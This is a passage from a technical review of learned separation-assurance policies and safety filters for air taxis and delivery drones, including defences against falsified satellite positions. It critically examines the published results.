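$$V(s) = \max_{\text{actions of both}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; d(t)$$

Here d(t) is the distance between the two aircraft. If V(s) is at least the minimum separation, the pair can stay safe. Choi and colleagues subtract the minimum separation from V and use the result, B, as a control barrier function. Because V accounts for the aircraft's limits on turning, braking and speed, the filter for a pair avoids the problem in the previous section, where the filter required more braking than the drone could produce. Computing V took less than an hour on one graphics card.

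Both aircraft then solve the same quadratic program:

$$\min_{a_1,\,a_2}\; \|a_1 - a_1^{\text{policy}}\|^2 + \|a_2 - a_2^{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot B \ge -\alpha B$$

Each aircraft carries out its own part of the solution.

Two aircraft never come closer than the minimum separation if they start with V at or above that minimum and both apply this filter. This holds if the model of their motion is exact, if each knows the other's state and proposed action, and if the condition is met at every instant. The simulated air taxis keep each action for one second, so the condition can fail between decisions, as it can with TRUST-UP.

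### More than two aircraft

When several neighbours are in range, the filter uses only the one with the lowest B. This avoids contradictory constraints within one program, but the neighbour an aircraft selects may not select it in return. If aircraft 1 selects aircraft 2, and aircraft 2 selects aircraft 3, then aircraft 1 computes a manoeuvre that assumes aircraft 2 will do its share, while aircraft 2 carries out the manoeuvre it computed for aircraft 3.

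Choi and colleagues therefore want aircraft to meet one neighbour at a time. They compute a *potential conflict range*, the smallest distance beyond which an aircraft can keep clear of another no matter what the other does. For air taxis with a minimum separation of 2,200 feet (671 m), this range is 4,600 feet (1,402 m). They prove that the ownship can stay separated from all its neighbours if it is pairwise safe with each of them and no more than one is within this range. This is because the ownship and the near neighbour cooperate, and each of the others is far enough away to stay clear whatever the ownship does.

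The proof covers only distances to the ownship. The paper acknowledges that two neighbours that both keep clear of the ownship may still come too close to each other. The proof also shows only that suitable actions exist, and nothing in flight forces the aircraft to take them or to meet one neighbour at a time. Safe separation is therefore not guaranteed for three or more aircraft, though the policy is trained to make the dangerous situations rarer.

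### Training with the filter switched on

The policy is a graph neural network, which can combine information from any number of neighbours. Its reward for reaching waypoints comes with a penalty when two or more neighbours are within the potential conflict range r:

$$C = \sum_{j:\,d_j<r} (r - d_j)\,d_j\,\max(0,\,c_j)$$

Here d is the distance to neighbour j, and c is the speed at which it is approaching. A neighbour that is moving away adds nothing to the penalty, and there is no penalty when there is only one neighbour, whatever its distance. For a given closing speed, the penalty peaks at half the potential conflict range, a distance close to the minimum separation for both types of aircraft in the study.

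A filter that is active from the start can prevent a policy from trying useful manoeuvres. The aircraft therefore fly without the filter or the penalty for the first half of training. The filter then comes on with a minimum separation of zero, which grows to its full value as training continues. This gradual increase in difficulty is called a *curriculum*.

Choi and colleagues tested the effect of each part on simulated Crazyflie drones. In one scenario, six drones each had to reach three waypoints and shared the first two. "Crowded" means two or more neighbours were within the potential conflict range.

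| Training | Waypoints reached | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 2.11 | 21.9% |
| Filter, no curriculum, no penalty | 2.20 | 17.1% |
| Filter and curriculum, no penalty | 2.33 | 16.9% |
| Filter, curriculum and crowding penalty | 2.42 | 15.1% |
| Filter, curriculum and penalty for every filter intervention | 1.74 | 6.9% |

Penalising every intervention was the most effective way to prevent crowding, but it made the drones fly too conservatively to finish their routes. The crowding penalty helped only a little, and in another scenario with three drones it reduced the number of waypoints reached from 2.78 to 2.71. All variants flew with the filter on, and no drone violated the minimum distance unless it started too close.

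The filter also worked with more drones than the policy was trained with. After training with four drones, 25 test runs with eight drones had no violations. Two competing methods, one using a learned barrier function and the other a simpler hand-built one, had violations in about 9% of the recorded data. Unlike Choi and colleagues' filter, the method with the learned function had no model of the drone's motion.

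### Merging and crossing over San Francisco Bay

The larger simulations use estimates of future peak demand around San Francisco Bay, with 500 passengers an hour at each landing site. In the merging scenario, eight air taxis from the north and east take off within a minute of each other and join one corridor to San Francisco. In the crossing scenario, 16 air taxis use two corridors, one from Fremont to San Francisco and the other from Oakland to Redwood City. All the air taxis fly at the same height.

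The minimum separation is 1,500 feet, taken from NASA's corridor design. Air taxis have no common separation standard, and researchers often use standards written for conventional aircraft. *Corridor Design and Separation Definition in Advanced Air Mobility* (Vinogradov, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 studies and found that only about a quarter dealt with separation distances.

Choi and colleagues ran each scenario 25 times with each of three policies. "Safety-blind" training had neither filter nor penalty.

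| Scenario | Training | Mean travel time | Below 1,500 ft | Crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Safety-blind | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging | Filter and curriculum, no penalty | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging | Filter, curriculum and penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing | Safety-blind | 987.4 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing | Filter and curriculum, no penalty | 780.5 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
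| Crossing | Filter, curriculum and penalty | 660.8 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both scenarios compared with training that ignored safety. Delays build up quickly because an aircraft that misses a waypoint may have to circle back, and a full circle takes at least 63 seconds.

The share of flying time spent below the minimum separation hardly changed at the crossing, but trips became much shorter, which makes the effect on separation harder to judge. Multiplying that share by travel time shows that the time below the minimum per trip fell by about three quarters at the merge and by about a third at the crossing. At the merge, safety-blind aircraft were crowded for a smaller share of their flying time than aircraft using the full method, but for longer per trip (about 16 seconds compared with 14), because their flights were longer.

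Training with the filter but without the penalty more than doubled the share of violations at the crossing. A policy trained this way may learn to rely on the filter for separation, and the filter can then fail when several aircraft meet, but the study does not test this explanation. Each entry in the table is based on 25 runs and has no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

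None of the policies eliminated violations, even though the same kind of filter kept the simulated drones apart. The drones can stop and accelerate in any direction, but the air taxis must fly at 30 m/s or more and can hardly brake, so they have fewer ways to escape situations the filter doesn't fully cover.

### Three drones in a room

The real flights were much smaller in scale. Three Crazyflies, flying at up to 1 m/s with a minimum separation of 0.5 m, passed through two shared waypoints and landed in separate places. A motion-capture system measured their positions, and a laptop ran a separate copy of the policy for each drone.

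The drones finished in 12.95 seconds with the full method and in 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The second run took longer because the filter kept one drone away from its first waypoint while the others were passing through, so it had to go around again. This clearly shows that a filter can delay a policy that has not trained with it. The result is weak evidence about air taxis, which cannot stop and have to sense each other without wall-mounted cameras.

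### Spacing aircraft without learning

Keeping aircraft from bunching up does not require a learned policy. Low, Aloor and colleagues (2026), in *Time-To-Reach Separation and Safety Filtering*, compute the shortest time each air taxi would need to reach the corridor entrance. The aircraft with the shortest time goes first, and the others speed up, slow down or take a longer path to arrive 10 seconds apart. A pairwise filter like the one above is the backup.

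Low and colleagues tested this with eight air taxis in 100 random scenarios and counted a run as successful only if every aircraft arrived without a single violation:

| Guidance | No filter | Pairwise filter | One joint filter for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each aircraft takes the fastest path | 19% | 90% | 72% |
| Arrivals 10 seconds apart | 43% | 95% | 93% |

The joint filter uses every aircraft's state and solves one large optimization problem for all of them, but it produced fewer clean runs than the pairwise filter. It spreads collision avoidance across all the aircraft, which made violations less severe but more frequent. More information and coordination at the last moment therefore did not make up for poor spacing beforehand. With the pairwise filter, the spacing delayed the last aircraft's arrival from 82 to 98 seconds on average.

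Nobody has compared this simple rule with the learned policy of Choi and colleagues under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much learning helps at a merge. It might help more in a network of corridors, where no single entrance determines the order.

### Policies without a filter

Several recent designs rely on reward alone. In *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026) trained air taxis to fly through one corridor, two corridors in a row, or a corridor that splits. The aircraft violated the 300 m minimum separation less than 8% of the time in light and medium traffic and about 17% in heavy traffic with a split.

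In a follow-up, *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks*, Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan (2026) trained a policy with five aircraft in one corridor and tested it, without further training, on networks of up to 18 corridors and 40 aircraft. In the largest network, at least 97% of the aircraft completed their routes, and up to 14 a minute left the network, close to the theoretical limit of 15. When some aircraft were slower than others, the faster ones learned to overtake in the gaps between corridors, where they could swing wide without crossing a boundary.

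Aloor and colleagues report how often aircraft were less than 150 m apart, which they describe as needing "tactical intervention". In the largest network, this happened 3.3% to 4.2% of the time. They put the figure at under 5% even in congested networks, but it reached 5.8% where two merges followed each other. The term understates how serious these events are, because the FAA's distance for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is 152 m. All these aircraft fly at the same height, so every one of these moments would be an NMAC by distance. The policy is meant to organise traffic flow, with a separate safety system underneath that would have to intervene often at these rates.

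*Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) describes a policy that can only speed aircraft up, slow them down or hold their speed. The policy is a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, but it compares aircraft instead of words and can handle any number of them. Aziz and Wei trained it in BlueSky on two routes crossing at random angles, then tested it in structured airspace, where fixed routes merge or cross, and in a stand-in for unstructured airspace, where each route is random.

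Their smallest network, with one transformer layer, had 0.002 NMACs per run, or one in 500 runs. A network with three layers had 0.037. Aziz and Wei suggest that the larger network may have needed more training or may have given too much weight to the reward for flying at the desired speed. Speed changes were much less effective on random routes, where aircraft pairs spent a total of 1,569 seconds per run below the minimum separation, compared with 30 and 97 seconds on the two fixed layouts. Even this figure understates the problem, because the simulation could remove an aircraft that had lost separation once it was able to stop. The minimum separation was 5 nautical miles (9.3 km), which is typical for airliners, so a loss of separation here can be far less dangerous than in the corridor studies.

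### When two companies share the sky

All the aircraft in these studies run the same policy, whereas Sharifi and colleagues study delivery drones from two companies that train separately. These drones also fly without a filter. In one set of tests, company A's drones can fly at 45 m/s and detect others 1,000 m away, while company B's can fly at 30 m/s and detect others 750 m away.

About three quarters of the remaining NMACs involved one drone from each company. Each merging point joins a company A route with a company B route, so most close encounters there are between companies anyway. The high share therefore does not necessarily mean that the two policies coordinate poorly.

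A learned policy did better alongside the rule-based method than alongside another learned policy. With different drones, NMACs fell from 0.22 to 0.006 per run, and with identical drones from 0.30 to 0.14. Flights were also shorter. With identical drones, they took about 7.5 minutes when both companies used learned policies. When only one did, its flights took 5.5 minutes and the rule-based company's took 5.0. This may be because it is easier to learn to fly alongside a fixed rule than alongside another policy that keeps changing during training. This would be a reason for regulators to require at least some operators to follow published rules.

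Sharifi and colleagues also conclude that the learned behaviour discriminates against the company with weaker drones, whose flights took 8.9 minutes, compared with 7.2 for the other company's. But at top speed and with no traffic, the weaker drones would take 5.7 minutes and the stronger ones 3.8, which is a larger gap in both minutes and percentage. Showing discrimination would require comparing each company's flight times with and without the other company's traffic.

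These are the main results for the learned policies:

| Study | Aircraft | Safety filter | Distance | How often aircraft came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 8 or 16 air taxis | Pairwise | 457 m | 0.021% (merging), 0.056% (crossing) of data |
| Aloor and Balakrishnan | 3 to 10 air taxis | None | 300 m | Under 8% of the time, about 17% in heavy split traffic |
| Aloor and colleagues | 10 to 40 air taxis | None | 150 m | 0.5% to 5.8% of the time in corridors |
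| Aziz and Wei | 1 to 20 air taxis | None | 152 m | 0.002 NMACs per run |
| Sharifi and colleagues | 20 drones | None | 100 m | 0.22 to 0.30 NMACs per run |

The filtered design has the lowest share of violations even though it must maintain the largest distance. However, traffic density, routes and permitted manoeuvres all differ, so the table cannot show how much of the difference in violations is due to the filter.

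### Wind, delay and aircraft that do not cooperate

Aloor and colleagues say their simulations leave out wind, delayed or lost messages, position errors, aircraft failures, diversions around weather and the third dimension. Choi and colleagues also simulate flight in two dimensions without wind, and do not examine the effects of limited communication range. Aziz and Wei assume accurate positions and error-free communication.

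Some of these omissions matter more than others. A steady, uniform wind leaves the relative motion of two nearby aircraft unchanged, so it would hardly affect a pairwise filter, though it would affect arrival times and could push aircraft out of a corridor. Gusts that hit only one of the two aircraft are more dangerous for separation.

Delay is a serious problem at these speeds. If two air taxis approach head-on, each at 90 m/s, the distance between them shrinks by 180 m in one second, more than the 150 m minimum separation in the corridor networks. Lost messages are also a problem for the pairwise filter, because both aircraft have to solve the same program, which contains both proposed actions. If one of them has outdated information, they solve different programs, and their combined manoeuvres may no longer be safe.

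If one aircraft does not cooperate at all, the other must do all the manoeuvring. Choi and colleagues describe a version of the filter for this case that assumes the intruder always does the worst thing possible. It needs much more room, up to the potential conflict range of 1,402 m for a minimum separation of 671 m. Taye, Valenti and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Scalable Real-Time Trajectory Planning Framework for Urban Air Mobility*, take a similar approach without reinforcement learning. Their planner estimates each intruder's reachable set from simulated flights, steers around it and blocks actions that lead to unsafe states. They tested it with up to 32 aircraft, also without wind. Both methods have difficulty in crowded airspace, where the regions to avoid can cover most of the sky.

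Another option is to include the disturbances in training. In *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations*, Fremond, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a ground-based service for drones and air taxis under noisy position data, lost communication and faulty sensors. They describe the service as a safety net, though it is itself a learned policy. When some of the traffic did not cooperate, the version trained with several disturbances at once had a third as many critical safety violations as one trained in ideal conditions. It was somewhat weaker when none of the traffic cooperated and aircraft changed their intentions mid-flight. Encounters with crewed aircraft remained hazardous because the service's short look-ahead time left it too little time to react.

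## Delivery drones with wrong satellite positions

Most of the corridor studies assume that every aircraft has exact positions for itself and its neighbours. Between tall buildings, satellite positions can be wrong by tens of metres, and an attacker can falsify them. Two 2026 studies from George Washington University examine ways to keep delivery drones apart when positions are wrong. Zongo and colleagues train a policy on falsified positions so that it learns to tolerate them. Zongo and Wei leave an ordinary policy unchanged and add a safety filter in flight. They compare two versions of the filter, one that overrides the policy's action and one that alters the positions the policy receives.

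Both studies simulate the same airspace in BlueSky. Two routes of about 10 km each cross at one waypoint and merge at a later one. The drones, modelled on Amazon's MK30, cruise at 20 m/s and can fly at 7.5 to 36 m/s. Like Sharifi and colleagues' delivery drones, they can only slow down, hold their speed or speed up, here in steps of 5 knots (2.57 m/s) once a second. The policy takes into account up to five intruders within 500 m. The threshold for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is 100 m, and position errors can reach 60 m along each axis.

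### How one bad signal spreads

A satellite receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites. Peretic, Christie and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Multipath and Non-Line-of-Sight Errors on Receiver Measurements*, describe how buildings block the direct path to a satellite and reflect its signal, making distance errors much larger than under an open sky. Zongo and colleagues cite position errors of 10 to 60 m in city streets.

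Air traffic controllers can check an airliner's position by radar. Small drones have no such check and rely on Remote ID, through which every drone broadcasts a position from its own satellite receiver. A drone therefore computes each separation as the difference between two satellite positions. If its own receiver is 60 m off, every intruder appears 60 m out of place. If an intruder's receiver is off, every drone in range has the wrong position for that intruder. A false signal covering the whole neighbourhood can cause both problems at once.

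Errors do the most harm when they point in opposite directions. Two drones 90 m apart are already in an NMAC, but if each reports a position 60 m further from the other, they appear to be 210 m apart. If an attacker moved both reported positions 60 m in the same direction, the distance between them would still be correct. Both studies let each position vary separately, so they include errors in opposite directions.

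### Training on the worst picture

Zongo and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the drones and a simulated attacker. Each second, the policy receives the true state S with probability 1 − R and a false state Ξ with probability R. The attacker can change each entry i of the state by at most κᵢ, which is 60 m for a position, 2 m/s for a speed and 5 degrees for a heading. The drones still move according to the true state, and the simulator computes the reward from the true distances. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the original version of this model, called *R-contamination*, which applies the uncertainty to how the state changes and not to what the policy observes.

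The attacker chooses the false state with the lowest value V, the one that would promise the worst return if it were true. Searching the whole range of allowed states would take too long, so Zongo and colleagues approximate V near the true state by its slope in each direction:

$$V(\Xi) \approx V(S) + \sum_i \frac{\partial V}{\partial S_i}\,(\Xi_i - S_i)$$

Each term in the sum involves only one entry, so the attacker can minimise them one at a time. If V rises with an entry, the attacker lowers that entry as far as the limit allows, and if V falls with it, the attacker raises it:

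$$\Xi_i = S_i - \kappa_i\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial S_i}\right)$$

This is the gradient-sign attack used on SafeDQN-X, with a separate limit for every input. On a conference poster, Zongo and colleagues draw the allowed states as a box and the false state as its lowest-value corner. In an invented example, V falls by 0.002 for every metre closer an intruder is along the route and by 0.01 for every metre per second faster it flies. The worst false state has the intruder 60 m closer and 2 m/s faster, which lowers V by 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14.

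The formula needs only one gradient calculation, whereas other adversarial training methods search for the worst input in many steps or train a second network to find it. Its error in estimating the worst value is at most (L/2)‖κ‖², where L limits how quickly the slope of V can change. Halving the position errors therefore cuts this bound to a quarter. But 60 m is a large error when the NMAC threshold is 100 m. The reward drops by 1 when a drone crosses that threshold, so the slope of V may change sharply nearby, and the corner chosen from the slope may not be the worst one.

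The lowest-value observation may not be the most harmful one. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the attacker instead chooses the observation that leads the policy to the worst action in the *true* state. Suppose two drones are 150 m apart before a merge. Zongo and colleagues' formula would tend to make them appear 30 m apart, and the policy would probably brake, perhaps needlessly and with another drone behind it. An attacker in the 2020 study could make them appear 270 m apart, so that the policy keeps its speed when it should slow down. Zongo and colleagues thus train mainly against false alarms, although hidden danger seems the more obvious threat.

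### Two ties on the policy

False observations alone can make training unstable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that simply adding them to the training data often made policies worse or did little against strong attacks. They therefore added a penalty for decisions that change when the observation changes, and Zongo and colleagues do the same. Their penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one set of action probabilities p is from another, q:

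$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

If the true picture leads to probabilities of 0.7 for slowing down, 0.2 for holding speed and 0.1 for speeding up, and the false picture leads to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.085. It is zero only if both pictures lead to the same probabilities.

Training takes place in two phases. Zongo and colleagues first train an ordinary policy on correct positions and freeze it as a "teacher". They then train a new policy with R between 0 and 0.5, using the teacher's value function to compute the false pictures. The new policy's training objective contains two extra penalties, called *regularisers*:

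- **Invariance:** the divergence between the new policy's decisions on the true picture and on the false one.
- **Anchoring:** the divergence between the teacher's decisions and the new policy's decisions, both on the true picture.

The two penalties depend on each other. A policy that always holds its speed, whatever it observes, incurs no invariance penalty but is useless for avoiding traffic. The anchoring penalty prevents this by keeping the policy close to one that already works. When Zongo and colleagues removed the anchoring penalty, training became unstable and the drones had many NMACs even with correct positions. Without the invariance penalty, the policy did well at low corruption but deteriorated sharply once R exceeded about 0.5.

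### What the bound limits

The invariance penalty also leads to a mathematical bound. Let B be the average divergence between decisions on the true and false pictures, and Q_max the largest absolute value that Q can take. A small divergence means that the action probabilities can shift only a little, and the cost of any shift is limited by Q_max. The expected loss from one decision on a false picture is therefore at most

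$$Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}.$$

Adding up the discounted losses over all future seconds, each with a probability R of a false picture, gives

$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}.$$

This limits the loss of expected return, which also includes penalties for changing speed and for being within 500 m of another drone. The limit applies to an average, not to the number or probability of collisions.

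With the study's discount of γ = 0.99 and R = 0.35, the factor in front of Q_max√(2B) is about 35. If B were 0.085, as in the example, the bound would be about 14 times Q_max. But returns lie between −Q_max and Q_max, so no policy can lose more than twice Q_max. The bound is informative only when B is below about 0.0017, which means that a false picture shifts the action probabilities by no more than about three percentage points. Zongo and colleagues do not report the B that their policy achieved, so it is unclear whether the bound is informative for that policy.

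Zhang, Chen and colleagues had earlier derived a bound from the largest change in the policy's decisions in any state, which is stricter than an average because it includes rare situations. But the constant that multiplies this change is very large, almost 20,000 times the largest possible reward when γ = 0.99.

### Five NMACs instead of eighteen

Zongo and colleagues tested both policies over 100 simulated episodes at each corruption rate R. With correct positions, the two policies were about equally safe. The ordinary policy had almost no NMACs up to an R of about 0.25, and the robust policy up to about 0.35. At R = 0.95, the ordinary policy had about 18 NMACs per episode and the robust one about 5.

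The improvement is therefore large under extreme corruption and modest at the lower rates. The comparison may also favour the robust policy. The false pictures in training come from the teacher's value function, so they target the ordinary policy's weaknesses. It is unclear from the description whether the tests used the same pictures, but if they did, an attack computed for the robust policy might do it more damage.

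A corruption rate of 35% is also less severe than it sounds, because each second is an independent draw. At R = 0.35, a run of false pictures lasts 1.5 seconds on average, during which a drone cruising at 20 m/s covers about 30 m. Then a correct picture arrives, and the policy can undo its mistake. At R = 0.95, the average run lasts 20 seconds, or 400 m of flight. Zongo and colleagues cite field tests in which 5% to 40% of attempts to falsify satellite positions succeeded, but that is the share of attacks that succeed, not the chance of a false picture in a given second, and a successful attack may keep the position wrong for minutes.

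The study compares the robust policy only with an ordinary one, so it cannot show whether training on these carefully chosen false pictures works better than simpler methods, such as adding random noise to the positions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty*, Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) trained one drone policy with such noise and one without it, and found little difference in losses of separation. Both did better than a rule-based method called MVP. This suggests that random noise may not be enough, although the result does not carry over directly because the drones in that study could change heading as well as speed.

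### Errors that persist

Zongo and colleagues say that their model leaves out the typical deliberate attack, in which the false position starts at the true one and drifts away slowly enough that the apparent motion stays plausible. The error then keeps the same direction from one second to the next. They expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as errors become more persistent. Their simulations also leave out delayed and lost broadcasts.

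*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) tested persistent errors on a single simulated drone flying among moving obstacles. When the drone's satellite position was off by a constant amount for the whole flight, the best existing robust training method got it to its destination in time on only 20% to 24% of flights, which was worse than an ordinary policy. Training against one kind of error can therefore make a policy worse at handling another.

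Panda and colleagues' own method succeeded on 99% to 100% of these flights. It starts with a robust policy and exposes it to increasingly strong false observations. At each stage, it keeps the distribution of errors in the policy's value predictions similar to that of the previous stage, so that the policy retains what it has learned. Training did not include a constant position error, so the method transferred to a new kind of error.

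Panda and colleagues also tested a gradually changing error that made nearby obstacles seem further away. Most policies still reached the destination, but the new policy took up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative. In the constant-error test, "success" means reaching the destination within 500 steps, which they caution does not measure collisions. The step counts don't measure safety directly either.

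### The worst state that fits the data

Zongo and Wei start from an ordinary policy and ask what a filter can do in flight. They use a different error model, in which the observed state o is a blend of the true state s and a false one, ξ:

$$o = (1-R)\,s + R\,\xi$$

Here R is the intensity of the error, not its probability. At R = 0.5, every observed position can be wrong by up to 30 m. In Zongo and colleagues' model, at R = 0.5, half the pictures are correct and the other half can be wrong by the full 60 m. The simulated attackers also differ. Zongo and Wei's attacker makes drones look further apart than they are and makes approaching drones seem to move away, whereas the other study's attacker causes false alarms. NMAC counts from the two studies therefore cannot be compared, even at the same R.

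The filter does not know the true R, so the engineer chooses an assumed level, R_max. With R_max = 0.7, each position could be wrong by 0.7 × 60 = 42 m and each speed by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 m/s. Among all the traffic situations that fit the observation within these limits, the filter looks for the most dangerous one, which it defines by a barrier function:

$$h = \|r\|^2 - 100^2 + \alpha\, r^{\top} v$$

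The vector r is the position of one drone relative to the other, and v is its relative velocity. When two drones fly straight towards each other, or one catches up with the other, the last term equals −α times the distance between them times their closing speed. The constant α, in seconds, sets the weight given to closing speed.

Suppose a drone is catching up with a slower one on the same route. The observed separation is 200 m, the closing speed is 10 m/s and α is 5 s:

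$$h = 200^2 - 100^2 - 5 \times 200 \times 10 = 20{,}000$$

In the worst case, both positions are wrong by 42 m, so the drones are only 200 − 84 = 116 m apart. Both speeds are wrong by 1.4 m/s, so the closing speed is 12.8 m/s:

$$h = 116^2 - 100^2 - 5 \times 116 \times 12.8 = -3{,}968$$

The same observation is comfortably safe if it is accurate and already unsafe if it is as wrong as the filter assumes.

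When two drones are close, the published worst-case formula can overestimate how far apart they are sure to be. It always moves both drones towards each other by the full 42 m along each axis, even if they pass each other on the way. Suppose one drone is 150 m ahead of another and 10 m to the side. The formula puts it 66 m ahead and 74 m to the other side, a distance of 99 m. The drones could be as close as 66 m, with no sideways offset. Stopping the shift along each axis when the offset reaches zero would fix this.

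### Overriding the action or changing the input

Both filters compute this worst state and then use it in different ways. The *action filter* tests each of the three possible actions against a barrier condition for discrete time steps:

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_k$$

Here γ is the share of h that the drone may lose in one step, not the discount factor. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) explains that this limit keeps h from falling below zero, as the continuous-time condition does. According to *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a value near 0 makes the filter intervene early, while a value of 1 only requires that h is not negative at the next step. Zongo and Wei use 0.2, so h may lose up to a fifth of its value each second.

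For the drone in the example, the three actions lead to these values of h one second later:

| Action | Starting from the observed state | Starting from the worst state |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 19,929 | −4,223 |
| Hold speed | 16,600 | −5,955 |
| Speed up | 13,350 | −7,607 |
| *Minimum required* | *16,000* | *−3,174* |

If the filter treated the observation as correct, it would allow the drone to slow down or hold its speed. In the worst state, no action meets the condition, because h would have to start recovering within one second and a 5-knot change is too small for that. The filter then picks the action that comes closest to meeting it, which is to slow down.

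The *observation filter* gives the policy the other drone's distance, 116 m, and closing speed, 12.8 m/s, then carries out the policy's chosen action without testing any actions itself. In this example, both filters would probably slow the drone down. They can differ in complicated traffic, where the policy may have learned that the better response to one drone is to maintain speed and leave room for another.

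### A tenfold reduction, except in good conditions

Overriding actions barely helped. With the standard setting of α = 5 s, NMACs were statistically indistinguishable from those of the unfiltered policy, whatever level of error the filter assumed. Changing the input helped a great deal. These are the results for R_max = 0.7, with 100 episodes for each entry and about 65 drones in each episode:

| Error intensity R | NMACs per episode, unfiltered | NMACs per episode, corrected input |
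|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mean over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average closest distance between drones also rose, from 250 m to 375 m. Such wide spacing suggests that the drones slow down often. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that the correction can lengthen flights and reduce the number of drones the airspace can handle, but they did not measure either effect.

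With R_max at 0.1, the correction was too small, and NMACs stayed high once the true intensity reached 0.25. With R_max at 1.0, the filter caused false alarms when the positions were only slightly wrong, and when the positions were accurate, the drones had more NMACs with the filter than without it. Zongo and Wei suggest values of 0.7 to 1.0 between tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs.

The test suits the correction unusually well because the simulated attacker makes the drones look further apart and the filter moves them back together. If the attacker uses its full allowance and the true intensity is also 0.7, the correction restores the true distance exactly. Reflections from buildings, however, sometimes make two drones look closer than they are. The filter then adds a second error in the same direction, and the policy may brake for a conflict that does not exist. This makes the row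 for R = 0 important, since it is the only one in which the correction is entirely unnecessary.

In that row, NMACs rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, but the increase could easily be chance, especially if one traffic jam can cause several NMACs in the same episode. Over 100 episodes, these rates correspond to about 2 and 8 NMACs. If the correction made no difference, ten NMACs would still split at least this unevenly about 11% of the time. At R = 0.25, the counts are about 19 and 2, and chance would produce such an uneven split only about once in 4,500 trials.

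The increase is still worth taking seriously. The filter with R_max = 1.0 also did worse than the unfiltered policy when positions were accurate, and unnecessary braking is a plausible cause. Suppose a drone's position is either accurate or wrong with an intensity of 0.25. At the rates in the table, the correction would cause more NMACs than it prevents if positions were accurate more than about 74% of the time. A run of 1,000 episodes with accurate positions would probably show whether the increase is real. If it is, an engineer could switch the correction on only where the receiver detects poor signals, though a skilled attacker would try to keep the signal looking good.

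### Why overriding actions failed

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to each method's time horizon. The barrier condition covers the next second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds. A filter that replaces one of these changes can disrupt the rest of the sequence. Correcting the input lets the policy choose the whole sequence.

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this in a simulation of a quadrotor flying around two obstacles. An ordinary barrier filter makes the smallest correction possible now, even if this leads to larger corrections later. Autenrieb and colleagues trained a network to estimate future corrections, which their filter takes into account while still strictly satisfying the barrier condition. This halved the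 total correction over 100 starting positions. The safety constraints held with either filter, so the result doesn't show that the new one prevents more collisions.

The explanation fits only part of Zongo and Wei's data. With R_max at 0.7 or below, the action filter seldom changed the policy's decision, so it had few opportunities to disrupt a learned sequence. It seems instead to have missed cases where it should have intervened. With R_max = 1.0, the filter overrode nearly every action when positions were accurate or nearly so. Disruption is more likely there, but the filter still did not improve safety.

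Zongo and Wei rule out a lack of permissible actions as the cause, because the filter almost always found at least one. But this is an average over all decisions, and NMACs are so rare that the filter could have found no permissible action before every one of them without noticeably changing the average. If 65 drones each fly 10 km at 20 m/s and decide once a second, an episode contains about 32,500 decisions. If both drones had no permissible action for the last ten seconds before every NMAC, this would affect only about 5 of those decisions, or 0.015%, at 0.24 NMACs per episode.

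The filter's results also depend on α. Two drones 300 m apart that close at 15 m/s would meet in 20 seconds. With α = 5 s, h is 57,500. With α = 20 s, it is −10,000, so the filter already treats them as unsafe. The action filter did worse as α rose, and at 20 s it was worse than no filter at all. But at 1 s, NMACs stayed moderate, which suggests that a well-tuned action filter might have helped somewhat.

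Zongo and Wei contrast this with the observation filter, whose results hardly changed with α, and call the filter robust to this setting. But α does not appear in their formulas for the worst positions and speeds, so the filter gives the policy the same input whatever α is. Any difference between its results at different values of α must come from chance.

They also note that their study put action filtering at a disadvantage, because they designed the barrier function by hand, added it to a policy that had trained without it, and let the filter choose between only three actions. A policy that trains with its filter, as in the air taxi study by Choi and colleagues, can learn to work with it. Other action filters handle uncertain positions differently. The Aerospace Controls Laboratory at MIT developed GUARDIAN for systems that use a neural network to estimate their own state. It uses network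 verification to find guaranteed limits on the estimate's error, then uses reachable sets to choose an action that is safe for every state within those limits. In simulations, it protected systems against false inputs that would otherwise have caused safety violations. Action filtering can therefore work with false observations, at least when the filter looks more than one second ahead.

### Who guarantees the result

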